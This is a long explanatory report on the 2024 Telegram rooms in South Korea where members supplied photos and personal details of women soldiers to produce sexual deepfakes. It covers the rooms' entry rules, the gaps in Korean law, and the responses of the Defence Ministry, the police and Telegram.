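# Telegram rooms that made sexual deepfakes of women in South Korea's military (2024)

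## South Korea's sexual deepfake crisis before the military rooms were reported

In August 2024, South Korean media reported Telegram chat rooms whose members shared photos and personal details of women in the armed forces so that others could make fake sexual images of them. The reports came during a national wave of such cases. *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn as digital sex crime surges* (Lee, 2024) listed university campuses, middle and high schools and military units among the settings of the rooms, and in all of them the people who posted the photos knew the women personally.

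### What a sexual deepfake is

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video made with artificial intelligence from a real person's photo, without that person's consent. The software usually puts a woman's face on someone else's naked body. Korean law uses the term "false video" (허위영상물), which also covers still images and audio.

Early face-swapping software needed many pictures of the target. Newer systems have already learned from huge collections of other people's images how faces and bodies look from different angles and in different light. They need only one clear photograph of a woman, such as a profile picture or a staff portrait, to reproduce her likeness. The resulting image shows her face on a body that isn't hers, and anyone who knows her will recognise her.

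A woman can become a target without ever having taken an intimate picture or spoken to the person who makes the fake. *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024) summarised local reports that abusers took photos from social media or secretly photographed women at home and at school. Many women responded by deleting every picture of themselves they could find online, but this could help only against strangers, because a classmate or colleague has other ways to get a photo.

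### Humiliation rooms and Telegram

Much of the abuse took place in humiliation rooms (능욕방), Telegram chat rooms where members share real or fake sexual images of women they know, together with insults and personal details. Some were called "mutual acquaintance rooms", where members looked for others who knew the same woman. A reporter who entered several rooms undercover described the entry rules in Truthdig's *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine* (2026). A newcomer had to give the administrator a photo of a woman he knew, her age, occupation and place of residence, and an invented sexual story about her. This is one journalist's account, and other rooms may have had looser rules. Where this rule applied, every member had exposed a woman he knew before he saw anything in the room.

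Chang Dahye, a researcher at the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, told Gong that most men who consume these images want to belittle women and win each other's approval by doing it. Money and personal grudges drive some of the others. Chang also said that the women targeted stop trusting the people around them, because the abuser is probably one of those people.

Telegram suited the sharing of sexual deepfakes in several ways. Administrators could close a room to anyone without an invitation link. The company kept its servers outside South Korea, and Korean police had great difficulty identifying account holders. Telegram also paid the owners of large channels, which broadcast to subscribers. Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, said in The Korea Daily's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn in South Korea* that owners with more than 1,000 subscribers received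 half of the advertising revenue.

South Koreans already associated Telegram with sexual abuse because of the Nth Room case. Between 2018 and 2020, the operators of several Telegram rooms blackmailed women and girls into filming themselves in sexual situations and sold access to the material for cryptocurrency. Investigators confirmed at least 103 victims, 26 of them minors, and the two main operators received sentences of 34 and 42 years. Those men had to find, deceive and threaten each victim, which a person making a sexual deepfake does not have to do.

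### How the 2024 wave surfaced

The first case to draw wide attention involved graduates of Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious. The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* reported 61 identified victims, 12 of whom had attended the same university as the main offender. Asia Economy reported that the crimes ran from July 2021 to April 2024. Police and prosecutors had earlier declined to pursue the case, and it moved forward largely because of Won Eun-ji, one of two activists who had exposed the Nth Room. According to Cho's *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes*, Won posed as a man on Telegram, spent more than two years gaining the main offender's trust, and arranged a meeting in southern Seoul on 3 April 2024, where police arrested him.

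The Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to ten years in prison that October. The court described the offence as "humiliation of acquaintances" and found that the victims had suspected every man they knew until the arrests, according to the ruling quoted in The Star's *Men jailed over deepfake porn* (2024). An appeal court cut the sentence to nine years in April 2025, taking settlements with victims into account, according to Asia Economy's *Accomplice Kang Also Has Sentence Reduced*.

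In the third week of August 2024 the media reported a second university case. A Telegram room with about 1,200 participants, reportedly running since 2020, had circulated sexual deepfakes of more than 30 women students at Inha University in Incheon, along with their phone numbers and addresses. Asia Economy's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate* gives the fullest account of how the case reached the police. From late 2023, people who had seen images of an Inha graduate in the room kept messaging her to ask whether they were real. She filed a complaint, and in February 2024 the university asked for an investigation. The police did not identify the people who ran the room, and the graduate eventually entered it herself, collected evidence and gave it to them. One man who had downloaded and shared fake images of her went to prison for a year.

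On 21 August the Hankyoreh, a Seoul daily, reported on a Telegram channel that generated sexual deepfakes. The newspaper put the number of users at about 227,000 in the article, which Lovstuhagen reposted as *With a click, 220,000+ member Telegram room generates illegal deepfake porn*. Its staff tested the channel with an AI-generated photo of a woman who did not exist and received a fake nude within five seconds. The channel charged for images after the first few.

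The figure of 220,000 counts users of a channel that worked as an automated service, though people often cite it as the number of Korean men in humiliation rooms. The users probably came from many countries, and they could not send each other messages or pictures through the channel. Nobody could tell from the outside what they did with the images. The figure is good evidence of how easy the images had become to get, but weak evidence of how many South Koreans were making them.

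On 27 August, Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* counted 8,397 members in ten regional "mutual acquaintance" chat rooms, and about 20,000 when it included a nationwide room and rooms for individual universities. The total may count some people more than once, because one person can join several rooms. Social media users were also sharing unverified lists of more than 200 schools with supposed victims.

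Police recorded 297 cases of sexual deepfake crime in the first seven months of 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023. Of the 178 suspects they booked, 74% were between 10 and 19 years old, so much of the first official response focused on schools. These ages may not represent all offenders, because they cover only the suspects police identified. Adults who hid more carefully, or whose victims never found out, would not be counted. Gong gives a 2023 arrest rate of 48% for sexual deepfake cases, far below the rate for other digital sex crimes.

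### The law in August 2024

South Korea already had a law against sexual deepfakes. Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes dates from 24 March 2020 and took effect on 25 June 2020. The Ministry of Justice's official English version (2023) titles it "Distribution of False Video Products", and the word "distribution" proved important.

The lawyer Jeon Su-yeon set out the full text in a paper for the YWCA of Korea's *딥페이크 성폭력 사태 관련 한국교회 긴급토론회*, an emergency forum that Korean churches held on the crisis. As it stood in August 2024, the article had four paragraphs:

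- The first punished anyone who, for the purpose of distribution, edited or synthesised a recording of a person's face, body or voice against that person's will, in a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The maximum was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won.
- The second set the same maximum for actually distributing such material, even if the person had agreed to the editing at the time.
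- The third raised the maximum to seven years for those who did it online for profit.
- The fourth increased the penalties by up to half for habitual offenders.

"Distribution" included selling, renting, providing and public display. The article did not cover making an image without intending to distribute it, or buying, keeping or watching one. The public could easily have missed these limits in 2020. Oh's *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment* relayed the Justice Ministry's announcement of the bill as covering anyone who produced or distributed the material, with no mention of purpose.

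Prosecutors had to prove the accused's purpose. In the Inha case, police caught a second participant in the room, but he escaped prosecution because he had no clear intent to distribute. Jeon also gives the example of a man who held up his phone to show friends a sexual deepfake, which did not count as "distributing" it under the statute. None of the four paragraphs covered a person who supplied a photo and ordered an image, so prosecutors would have had to treat him as an instigator or accomplice of the maker.

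Since May 2020, possessing or watching real footage filmed without consent had been punishable under Article 14 by up to three years in prison. A separate statute set a minimum of one year for possessing or watching sexual material that showed minors, and Jeon treats fake images of minors as covered. But keeping a convincing sexual deepfake of an adult, including a woman soldier, did not carry a risk of prison.

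Members of the National Assembly introduced two bills in 2021 to punish possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes, but neither became law. In 2022, Jo and Jang reported this gap in the law in *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*. The Assembly changed the law only in September 2024, after the scandal. Courts were lenient even where the law did apply. The broadcaster MBC found that about half of the defendants received suspended sentences, and Asia Economy counted four prison terms in 71 trial and appeal rulings between 2020 and 2023.

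Before 2020 prosecutors had even fewer legal grounds for charging people over sexual deepfakes, as a case from the military courts shows. The Supreme Court of Korea (2023) decided the case, 2020Do1669, on 14 December 2023. In April 2017 a man sent a stranger online the photo, name, age and address of a 20-year-old woman and asked for a composite of her face on a naked body. By mid-November he had placed seventeen such orders. He then lost his phone, and the person who found it saw some of the composites while looking for the owner's name. The finder gave the phone to one of the women in them, who went to the police. The man had enlisted by then, so the case went to military prosecutors, and the High Military Court convicted him in January 2020.

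South Korea had no law on sexual deepfakes in 2017, so prosecutors charged him with instigating the manufacture of obscene objects under Article 244 of the Criminal Act. The Supreme Court reviewed that charge on its own initiative and rejected it. The Act covers documents, drawings, films and other objects, and the court had held since 1999 that a computer file is none of these. The man had ordered and received files, so he had not instigated the manufacture of an obscene object. The judges also excluded the composites as evidence because police had searched the phone without giving him the chance to be present.

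The court found no fault with his separate conviction for defamation, which was based on a false sexual claim he wrote about one of the women when he sent in her photo. But because a single sentence covered all the charges, the court quashed the entire sentence and sent the case to the Seoul High Court. As the court read it, the criminal law in 2017 did not cover ordering the picture. Article 14-2 did not apply to acts committed before it existed.

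### Women in the armed forces

South Korea conscripts only men. Women volunteer and serve as officers and non-commissioned officers. They are a small minority, and the lowest ranks are entirely male. A young woman sergeant or lieutenant may command conscripts of about her own age. She often lives on or near the base with the people she works with, and they know her name, rank and unit. If one of them posts her photo in a humiliation room, she can't easily avoid him, even if she finds out who he is.

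The military also had a poor recent record of treating women who reported sexual violence. In 2021, two non-commissioned officers, one in the Air Force and one in the Navy, took their own lives after reporting it. That September, a joint committee of civilians, officials and military representatives adopted 21 recommendations, including measures to prevent sexual violence and protect victims.

Larger changes followed in July 2022, when civilian police and courts took over sexual crimes involving military personnel, as well as crimes that soldiers had committed before they enlisted. The High Military Court closed, and the National Human Rights Commission gained a military human rights protector with power to investigate abuses. Military police continued to investigate secondary victimisation, the harm that a victim suffers from others after the original crime. Critics feared that this would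 undercut the reform.

The Defence Ministry also built up its own offices. The organisation chart in its statistical yearbook, *국방통계 연보* (2025), shows a division for preventing and responding to sexual violence and a gender equality team at the end of 2024. A soldier who learned in August 2024 that someone had made a sexual deepfake of her could take the crime to civilian police, but she still depended on the military for her safety at work and for any action against the colleague who might have supplied the photo.

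## How the rooms targeting women soldiers worked

By 26 August 2024, pictures of a Telegram room called the "Military Supplies Warehouse Waiting Room" were spreading quickly on South Korean social media. They included a notice in which the operator told newcomers how to join. The Asia Business Daily's *Strip Female Soldiers and Destroy Them* described the notice and paraphrased or quoted several posts by members.

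### How the rooms came to light

An anonymous activist who ran an X account called Queen Archive helped draw attention to the rooms. Daily SumUp's *S. Korea's deepfake sex crimes are more severe than ever imagined* reproduces part of her 28 August interview with the Chosun Ilbo, a national daily. Four days earlier, she had seen a post on an online forum about a Telegram group in the city of Daegu whose members made sexual deepfakes of women they knew. She wrote about it on X, and a reader told her of another group with teenage victims. She then joined several groups undercover, published what she found and asked victims and witnesses to contact her. At one stage she was receiving eight reports a minute.

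BOOM's *South Korea's Deepfake Porn Crisis* (2024) quotes another part of the interview, in which Queen Archive says she entered a humiliation room with 1,932 members and separate sub-rooms for cousins, mothers, sisters and acquaintances. There she learned of a group that targeted women soldiers. She does not say in these passages that she entered that group herself or took the screenshots of it. X had suspended her account by 30 August, which makes her original posts hard to check.

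Many of the claims circulating that week were impossible to verify. Perryer (2024), in *Deepfake deluge enrages South Korea*, traced how anonymous X users passed on screenshots from Telegram, some with English translations beside the Korean text. One post from 24 August announcing a new Nth Room case had more than 18 million views by 4 September. Many screenshots did not show which room they came from, and outsiders could not enter closed rooms to compare. Raphael Rashid, a journalist in Seoul, told Perryer that a lot of the information was third- or fourth-hand, although he believed many of the rooms had real victims.

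There is better evidence for the military case than for most others. On 2 September, Woo Jong-su, head of the police's national investigation office, told reporters that the room with sexual deepfakes of women soldiers had disappeared on the day the media reported it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Reports of 'Telegram Deepfake Rooms' Victimization Increase Tenfold*. A week later, the Defence Ministry said it had identified 24 victims in the military. These statements leave little doubt that the room existed and that women in the forces were victims of this crime, but the evidence for the room's rules is still the screenshots.

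### The entry procedure

According to the notice, a man who wanted to join had to do the following:

1. He chose a woman soldier and sent the operator a photo of her in uniform.
2. He added her phone number, unit, rank and age. Army Technology, a trade news site that relayed the Hankyoreh's reporting, also lists her name and Instagram account among the details that members sent in.
3. He sent the woman an abusive message, which the operator called a "humiliation message".
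4. He sent the operator a picture that proved how she had reacted.

After the Inha University case became public in the third week of August, the operator posted another notice saying that, for the time being, he would admit only people who had sent the message. This suggests that he had sometimes let people in without it, so some existing members may have supplied only a photo and personal details, or nothing at all.

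Truthdig's undercover reporter met a similar demand for a photo and personal details in other rooms, but the military room also required applicants to contact the woman.

Every applicant who followed the rules gave the operator a new target, with a usable photograph and enough information for other members to identify and contact her. Army Technology reports that some members sent in the material and others made the fake images. It is unclear whether they made them by hand or used an automated service. Lee reported that members of some rooms exposed that week shared links to automated programs, while members of other rooms exchanged finished images.

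The procedure also gave each new member a reason to keep quiet. He had given the operator a colleague's or acquaintance's details and harassed her, and the operator had a record of both. If he went to the police, he would have to explain his own part. The abusive message left evidence on the victim's phone.

The timing of the additional notice suggests that the operator was also trying to keep out reporters, activists and police. An outsider could meet a demand for a photo and personal details by inventing a woman, much as the Hankyoreh had done with its test photo. Proof of a real woman's reaction is harder to fake, and an honest investigator would not abuse a woman to get it, though an investigator could still have staged the exchange with a colleague's help.

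Because of the rule, the woman received a hostile message on her own phone from an applicant who knew her rank and unit. If she replied, the operator and perhaps the members could see what she wrote. If she didn't, the applicant had no reaction to submit, so he had an incentive to write again or to write something worse. She had no way of knowing that the message was part of an admission test, or that an image of her might follow.

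Participants in other rooms also used victims' reactions as entertainment. Queen Archive described a separate room that members had set up to humiliate one woman. According to BOOM, she said more than 1,000 participants contacted the woman and shared her responses.

It is uncertain how many women soldiers received such messages. In September 2024 the counselling office, a civic group's service for victims of sexual violence in the military, took reports from seven women. None of them had discovered the fake images herself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Real Names and Ranks Exposed*. Any such messages these women received had therefore not alerted them to what was happening on Telegram. This is consistent with the notice, because an abusive message need not mention an image.

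### The language of the rooms and the apparent motive

Members called women soldiers "military supplies" (군수품), a term that normally covers things an army issues and stores, such as rations, clothing and ammunition. The room's name described it as a warehouse for them. In the notice, the operator told each applicant to submit the woman he wanted to "turn into" military supplies, so the phrase also referred to the abuse itself. The term described a sergeant or an officer as an object that belonged to the unit and any of the men could use. One post named a woman and presented her as the members' meal for the day.

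Other posts expressed resentment of women's position in the forces. One writer could not forgive women soldiers, though the published text mentions nothing any of them had done. Another argued that women felt superior only because they wore the uniform, and that without it they would have nothing but shame. A sexual deepfake puts this idea into practice by replacing the uniform with a naked body. Yet the women's rank seems to have been part of the appeal for these members. The counselling office found that the images reported to it carried real names and ranks, so anyone who knew the women could recognise them.

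In the posts that The Asia Business Daily published, users complained about women's status. They did not mention male-only conscription, another possible source of resentment.

A professor surnamed Son saw a similar motive in humiliation rooms generally, regarding them as part of a backlash against feminism in which men punish women by humiliating them. Herlivery's *The stigma of being the number one country for deepfake sexual exploitation* (2024) reprints Son's comments to the newspaper Women News. Son pointed to Telegram conversations about women's rights having gone too far. Son also linked the rooms to an older online culture in which men praised one another for uploading secretly filmed images, which fits Chang Dahye's point about men seeking each other's approval.

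Men soon punished journalists in the same way. By 30 August, a Telegram room had appeared for making fake images of reporters who covered the crisis, and participants wrote that reporters should suffer too, according to a Media Today article in the same newsletter.

The published posts came from only a few members of the military room, probably some of the angriest. Other members may have joined for the images, out of curiosity, or because of a grudge against one woman. The posts are better evidence of the attitudes the operator allowed and encouraged than of what hundreds of people believed.

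### Members, victims and dates

Two sets of figures appeared in the press.

| | Army Technology, relaying the Hankyoreh | The Asia Business Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 850 | More than 900 |
| Women targeted | At least 30, from the army, navy and air force | No figure |
| Active since | 8 August 2024 | No date |
| Who the members were | No direct statement | Mostly active-duty soldiers, with no source given |

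The membership figures are close enough that they could describe the same room on different days. If it opened on 8 August and had 850 members by about 26 August, an average of 47 people joined each day. That is a lot for an operator who was supposed to check a photo, personal details and a victim's reaction for each of them. He may have applied the rules loosely, or many members may have moved over together from an earlier room. Some of the 900 may also have been applicants who had not yet gained entry to a main room, as the words "Waiting Room" suggest.

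The number of victims also fits poorly with strict enforcement. If all 850 members had submitted a woman, each of the 30 known victims would have been submitted by about 28 members on average. Several men could have named the same woman, particularly if they served in one unit, but this probably does not explain the whole difference. Either most members had submitted nobody, or the Hankyoreh, which reported "at least" 30 victims, could identify only a small share of the women. The Defence Ministry had identified 24 victims by 9 September, but its count does not show which explanation is right because it covered sexual deepfake victims across the military, whether or not their images had appeared in this room.

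The victims came from all three services, which shows that the room brought together people who knew women in different parts of the armed forces, rather than a private group within one barracks. The room's members may not have known each other.

Reports differ on whether there was one room or several. The Asia Business Daily and Woo referred to a single room, as did the news agency Yonhap in a report that The Korea Times published as *7 complaints of deepfake porn targeting female soldiers filed* (2024). Lee wrote of "chatrooms" connected to military units. The counselling office used the name "Women Soldiers Humiliation Room" (여군능욕방), which could be the title of a second room or a description of the first.

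Reports also conflict on when the abuse on Telegram stopped. A week after Woo said the room had disappeared, Lim wrote in *Military blocks internal photo access after identifying 24 victims* that a room targeting women soldiers was reportedly in operation. Lim may have been repeating the August reports, or members may have opened a replacement. According to Army Technology, operators often deleted such channels and created them again, which would also mean that the number of victims could be much higher than 30. Most likely, there was one prominent room in August 2024 and an unknown number of others before or after it. Gong wrote on 6 September that the number of humiliation rooms nationwide was still unclear.

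### Whether the members were serving soldiers

The claim that most members were on active duty made the case especially alarming because it implied that the women were working alongside hundreds of their abusers. The Asia Business Daily introduces the claim with "it is known that", a phrase Korean newspapers often use for information they have received but not confirmed. The article does not identify who supplied the information or explain how anyone could have determined the occupations of 900 anonymous users.

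The entry procedure is some indirect evidence that members were the women's colleagues, who are the people most likely to have a woman's photo in uniform, her phone number, her unit and her current rank. Army Technology wrote that only officials and non-commissioned officers could see these details on the military's internal network. That would point to career personnel instead of conscripts, but only if the details came from the network. A ministry official said it was not known whether anyone had used photos from there for sexual deepfakes, according to The Korea Times' *Soldier photos in military intranet made unavailable to prevent deepfake crimes* (2024).

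Other people could have had the same information. A former boyfriend, a school friend or a relative might know a woman's rank and have her number, and some women post pictures of themselves in uniform. Men who had recently finished their service would still have photos and contacts from their old units. Most South Korean men serve as conscripts, so knowing military slang and ranks does not show that someone is a soldier rather than a civilian. As far as the notice shows, the operator asked applicants for information about the woman but not for proof that they were soldiers.

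An earlier case makes it plausible that a large group of soldiers was involved. In 2023 the broadcaster SBS found a Telegram room where about 700 people shared hundreds of photos and dozens of videos, including images secretly taken of fellow soldiers. The Asia Business Daily's *Fit Senior Officer* describes the participants as apparent active-duty soldiers and reservists, and says the operator's identity was unknown. The evidence that they were soldiers has the same weakness, since it relies on how they presented themselves.

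The evidence that individual soldiers commit this crime is firmer. Edaily's *동료 여군 얼굴로 딥페이크* (September 2026) reported that investigators had booked a serving army sergeant in Paju, near the border with North Korea, on suspicion of making sexual deepfakes of women including fellow soldiers. The newspaper did not link him to the 2024 rooms, and one suspect two years later is not enough to establish who their members were.

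Fellow soldiers saw some of the images in 2024. They discovered four of the seven cases reported to the counselling office, though they could have come across the material outside the room or looked for it to help.

Police had not confirmed the claim when the story broke. Woo said on 2 September that officers were still trying to find leads, and on 7 October the counselling office was waiting for someone to identify the perpetrators before it could begin legal support. Serving soldiers may well have been among the members, perhaps in large numbers, but the available evidence does not show that they were the majority.

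## What the military and a victims' support group did

### The task force and its first measures

The Defence Ministry set up a task force under Vice Minister Kim Seon-ho on 29 August 2024, within days of the first reports about the military rooms. According to Lim, its members reviewed new cases and the overall situation every day. Police told The Asia Business Daily that the best-known room had disappeared once the media reported it. The task force would therefore have had to rely on screenshots, saved images and whatever victims and investigators could supply.

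The ministry's first measure for the whole force was to hide photos of soldiers, officials and civilian employees on the Onnara System and on unit homepages on the internal network. The Asia Business Daily's *Stop Deepfakes... Military Implements 'Photo Privacy' Measures on Internal Network* reports that the change took effect on 5 September. Only authorised staff, such as personnel managers, still had access. Previously, ordinary users could look up a colleague's picture, and a ministry official quoted in The Korea Times said they could download it too.

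The ministry had identified 22 victims by 6 September and 24 by 9 September, when it announced its other measures. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Operates 'Deepfake TF'... 24 Victims Confirmed* and Lim list much the same help for the victims. The task force reported their cases to the police and put them in touch with organisations that get images deleted. It also offered counselling, medical and legal help, and temporary leave.

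Leave was one of the few ways to protect a woman at work while nobody knew who had supplied her photo, though it meant that she was the one who had to go away. In sexual violence cases, the military usually separates the victim from the perpetrator, but a commander can't do that without knowing who the perpetrator is.

Commanders also had to give all military personnel special training on sexual deepfakes before the Chuseok holiday on 17 September. This was eight days after the announcement, which left time for little more than a talk in each unit. The ministry declared a special reporting period for these crimes that ran until October. It does not appear to have published the number of reports it received or any assessment of the training.

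### The counselling office's campaign

The counselling office ran its own reporting campaign from 3 to 30 September. It let women get help from outside the military, which mattered because anyone in a victim's unit could have been the source of her photo. Seven women came forward, and the office published its findings on 7 October.

None of them had found the images herself. Besides the four who learned of them through fellow soldiers, two heard from the ministry's Investigation Headquarters and one from a stranger, according to The Asia Business Daily. A colleague who told a victim had to explain how he or she had seen the picture, and some must have preferred to say nothing.

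The real names and ranks on the images made the humiliation worse but probably also helped the ministry's investigators trace the two women they contacted.

The counselling office also concluded from how the women had found out that the images were not confined to one Telegram room, and that people could save them and pass them on. This is very likely true of any image posted to hundreds of people, but the seven cases are only modest evidence for it, because the four fellow soldiers could have seen the pictures in the room before it closed.

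The women also gave the office fake images of other women soldiers, and the office described the harm to those women as serious too. It did not say how many other women there were. Some may not have known that the images existed, and the seven cases would include them only if they had contacted the office themselves.

The office helped get images deleted when the woman wanted this. It planned to begin legal and medical support once the perpetrators were identified. It also demanded that the ministry inspect its systems for protecting personal information and take responsibility for its part in the response, including identifying the perpetrators.

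The ministry had already hidden the staff photos for a month by then, so the office evidently did not think that was enough. The ministry does not seem to have replied in public. It could not have met the second demand alone, because civilian police investigate sexual crimes by soldiers, but it controlled the records of its own network and could question people in the women's units.

### Where the photos came from

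The counselling office found that most of the images of the seven women used everyday photos of them in uniform. Many of the images they handed over of other women used military ID photos, which appeared to be the ones registered in the ministry's personnel system. The shorter Yonhap report in The Korea Times mentions official profile images and everyday photos together and does not distinguish between the two groups of women.

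The two kinds of photo point to different sources. An everyday picture in uniform could come from a colleague's phone, a group chat or the woman's own social media account, but ID portraits circulate much less widely. A man who had ID portraits of several women from different units could most easily have got them from a system that stored everyone's portraits.

The counselling office said the photos appeared to come from the personnel system. It inferred this from how they looked, and presumably had no access to the system to compare them. The same portrait might also be on a woman's messaging profile, on a photographed identity card, or in a file she had sent to a colleague.

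The ministry was better placed to find out whether anyone had misused the intranet photos. It could have compared the fake images with its own files and, if the Onnara System recorded downloads, checked who had saved the women's portraits. Its official did not know whether the photos had been misused and described hiding them as a precaution. In statements reported that September, the ministry did not say whether it had made either check.

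Army Technology went further and wrote that earlier investigations had shown the abuse of intranet photos. It doesn't identify any investigation, and the claim comes immediately after the official's statement that the ministry did not know. The writer may have meant the Hankyoreh's report on the Telegram room, which the article discusses next, but a list of the details that members sent in does not show where they got them. Some of the ID photos probably came from the military's own systems, but nobody has proved it.

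### What hiding the photos could prevent

Hiding the photos stopped soldiers from looking up women they had never met and saving clear portraits of their faces. The software needs only one good picture, so this helped protect women who kept their photos off social media. It also made it harder for one person to collect portraits of many women quickly.

The measure did not affect portraits that people had already downloaded, or the everyday photos that were the source of most of the images showing the seven women. The published accounts mention only photos. If names, units and phone numbers stayed visible on the internal network, a man who already had a snapshot of a colleague could still look up the other details that the room's operator required.

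Staff with authorised access are another weak point, as a later civilian case shows. A man in his thirties who maintained computers at 19 schools in the Busan area copied about 220,000 photos and videos from staff machines and made 20 sexual deepfakes, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“PC 점검한다더니”…女교직원 194명 사진 빼돌려 딥페이크 영상 만든 30대男* (2026). He copied pictures of 194 women, according to the headline. He received three years in prison for these and other sexual offences. He took the files from individual computers, not a central directory, so the case is only loosely comparable to the Onnara System. But his job gave him access, and personnel managers and technicians in the military have similar opportunities. Giving fewer people this access and recording which files they open both help.

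### Why the victim counts differ

Three figures for the number of victims appeared within about six weeks, and each measures something different.

| Figure | Who counted | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 | The Hankyoreh | Women targeted in one Telegram room | Late August 2024 |
| 24 | Defence Ministry task force | Sexual deepfake victims it had identified anywhere in the military | 9 September 2024 |
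| 7 | The counselling office | Women who reported to the office themselves | 3–30 September 2024 |

Some of the ministry's 24 may not have been from that room, so it may have missed more than six of the Hankyoreh's 30. The ministry's count was also still rising, by two in the three days before the announcement.

The counselling office's figure is the smallest because a woman had to do the most to be counted. She had to learn about the images, know that the office existed and decide to contact it, all within four weeks. A woman satisfied with the ministry's help had no reason to call.

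The figures also overlap to an unknown extent, so they can't be added together. The two women who heard from the ministry's investigators were probably in the ministry's records too, although the investigators may have reached them after 9 September. One woman could be in all three counts. If nobody told a woman, the police or the ministry that her image was circulating, she would be missing from the two lower figures, and also from the Hankyoreh's if its reporters never saw her picture.

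The ministry does not appear to have published a later total of victims or any number of suspects. In 2024 the military introduced an app and websites that let personnel report sexual harassment and violence, including from outside the internal network. *2024년 주요사업 성과*, the annual results of the ministry's IT agency (국방전산정보원), lists 409 requests for counselling for November 2023 and 507 for November 2024. These figures cover a much broader problem than sexual deepfakes, which the agency does not count separately. The 24% increase could reflect more abuse, greater willingness to report it or an easier way to do so.

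### Policy plans for 2025 and 2026

In its annual plan for military service policy for 2025, *군인복무기본정책 시행계획* (2025), the ministry acknowledged that prevention training needed to reflect recent trends such as sexual deepfakes. The plan for 2026, *군인복무기본정책 시행계획* (2026), repeats that sentence word for word, which suggests that the ministry did not consider this work finished. The ministry also planned to train more instructors for its gender-awareness classes, from 550 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. These classes cover sexual violence and equality in general, so the increase is little indication of how much time soldiers spend learning about deepfakes.

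In 2025 the ministry strengthened the role of its specialist counsellors. When staff brief a commander on a reported case, a counsellor is supposed to be present and to advise on what the victim wants, how she is coping and how to prevent further harm to her. The ministry also planned to refer more victims to civilian services, including the national support centre for victims of digital sex crimes, with which it intended to sign an agreement in 2026. This could help a woman soldier when a fake image of her is online, because a unit counsellor has no particular expertise in getting pictures removed.

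The 2026 plan also schedules a survey of sexual violence in the military for July to September. If the questions cover sexual deepfakes, the survey could give a better idea of how common they are than any count of reports. It would still miss women who do not know that someone has made a deepfake of them.

Disciplinary rules were slower to change. In June 2020, after a 19-year-old army private was involved in the "Doctor's Room", one of the Telegram rooms in the Nth Room case, the ministry announced that it would write disciplinary rules for digital sex crimes, as Yang reported in *Ministry of National Defense Establishes Disciplinary Regulations for Private First Class Iwonho*. A specific standard for sexual deepfakes appears only in the 2026 plan, with a deadline of February that year, about 17 months after the military rooms became public. The same item covers stalking, workplace bullying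 and drug offences. It is unclear whether the ministry met the deadline.

Even without a specific standard for sexual deepfakes, commanders could discipline a soldier for making one by treating it as another form of sexual misconduct. A specific standard should lead to similar penalties for soldiers who do the same thing in different units.

Because civilian police handle sexual crimes, a commander may not learn that a soldier is a suspect unless the police notify the unit. In both years, the ministry listed missed notifications, and the limits they place on discipline, among the problems it wanted to settle with civilian investigators. For 2026, it added a plan to cross-check cases where no notice had arrived.

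The disciplinary panels that decide penalties in sexual violence cases consist entirely of soldiers and the military's civilian employees. An outside expert may advise them but has no vote. In June 2024, before the rooms became public, a member of the National Assembly introduced a bill to add civilian members in cases of wide public concern. The bill went to a subcommittee that September and was still there when the ministry wrote its 2026 plan. The ministry was considering whether at least one civilian should have a vote in sexual cases, as it had been a year earlier.

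Neither plan includes a measure on staff photos or on access to personnel data. The ministry may have dealt with these elsewhere, for example in its security rules, but nothing in the plans indicates that it carried out the inspection the counselling office had asked for.

### The Paju case

On 11 September 2026, about two years after the ministry announced its 24 victims, Edaily reported the case of the army sergeant in Paju, whom investigators suspect of making sexual deepfakes of fellow soldiers and other women. Nothing links him to the 2024 rooms. He is a *jungsa*, the second of the four main grades of non-commissioned officer, not a conscript.

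Hiding portraits on the internal network does little to protect women from a colleague who can photograph them himself. The sergeant was still only a suspect when Edaily published its report. If investigators establish that he made the images, his unit will have to decide on a penalty. The deepfake standard planned for February 2026 would apply only if the ministry had adopted it before he acted.

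## Police, Telegram and the change in the law

### Jurisdiction over the members

A reform that took effect on 1 July 2022 allowed civilian police to investigate the members of the military rooms whether or not they were soldiers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Revised Military Court Act to Take Effect on July 1*. Activists had argued that commanders could influence prosecutions in the military courts, as JURIST's *South Korea passes legislation to hear military sex crime and homicide cases* (2021) reported.

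Civilian investigators had already handled many sexual violence cases from the military when the rooms came to light. Asia Business Daily's *Over 90% of Military Crimes Transferred to Civilian Jurisdiction Are 'Sexual Violence'* reports that the military passed 410 cases to them in the second half of 2022, of which 375 involved sexual violence. In 149 of these, the victim was also in the military.

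No arrest, charge or conviction over the military rooms appears to be on public record. Some members may still have faced prosecution. Korean courts leave names out of the rulings they publish, and police count cases by offence, so a member's case could be in the national figures without any mention of the room.

### Telegram begins to cooperate

On 2 September 2024 the National Police Agency announced an inquiry into whether Telegram had abetted the spread of sexual deepfakes, as DW's *South Korea opens Telegram deepfake porn probe* (2024) reported. According to Gong, Korean police had never investigated the company before. The inquiry was preliminary, the stage before police formally open a case, and it was still at that stage three weeks later, according to Daum News' *Over 1,400 busted as police go undercover in war on deepfake porn*. Police do not appear to have charged the company since.

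Telegram responded within days, apologizing to the KCSC for a "miscommunication" and removing 25 videos the KCSC had identified, according to DW's *South Korea: Telegram apologizes for deepfake porn* (2024). The KCSC also asked for a hotline, starting with a dedicated email address. At the end of September, the KCSC said Telegram had promised zero tolerance of illegal deepfakes, according to AP's *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*.

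Twenty-five videos was a small number compared with the nearly 6,500 requests to act on sexual deepfakes that the KCSC had received in the first seven months of 2024. Over the full year, it asked platforms to remove or block such material 23,107 times, up from 7,187 in 2023. Those figures cover all platforms and come from Baek and Park's *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (2025), a report for a women's policy institute in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul.

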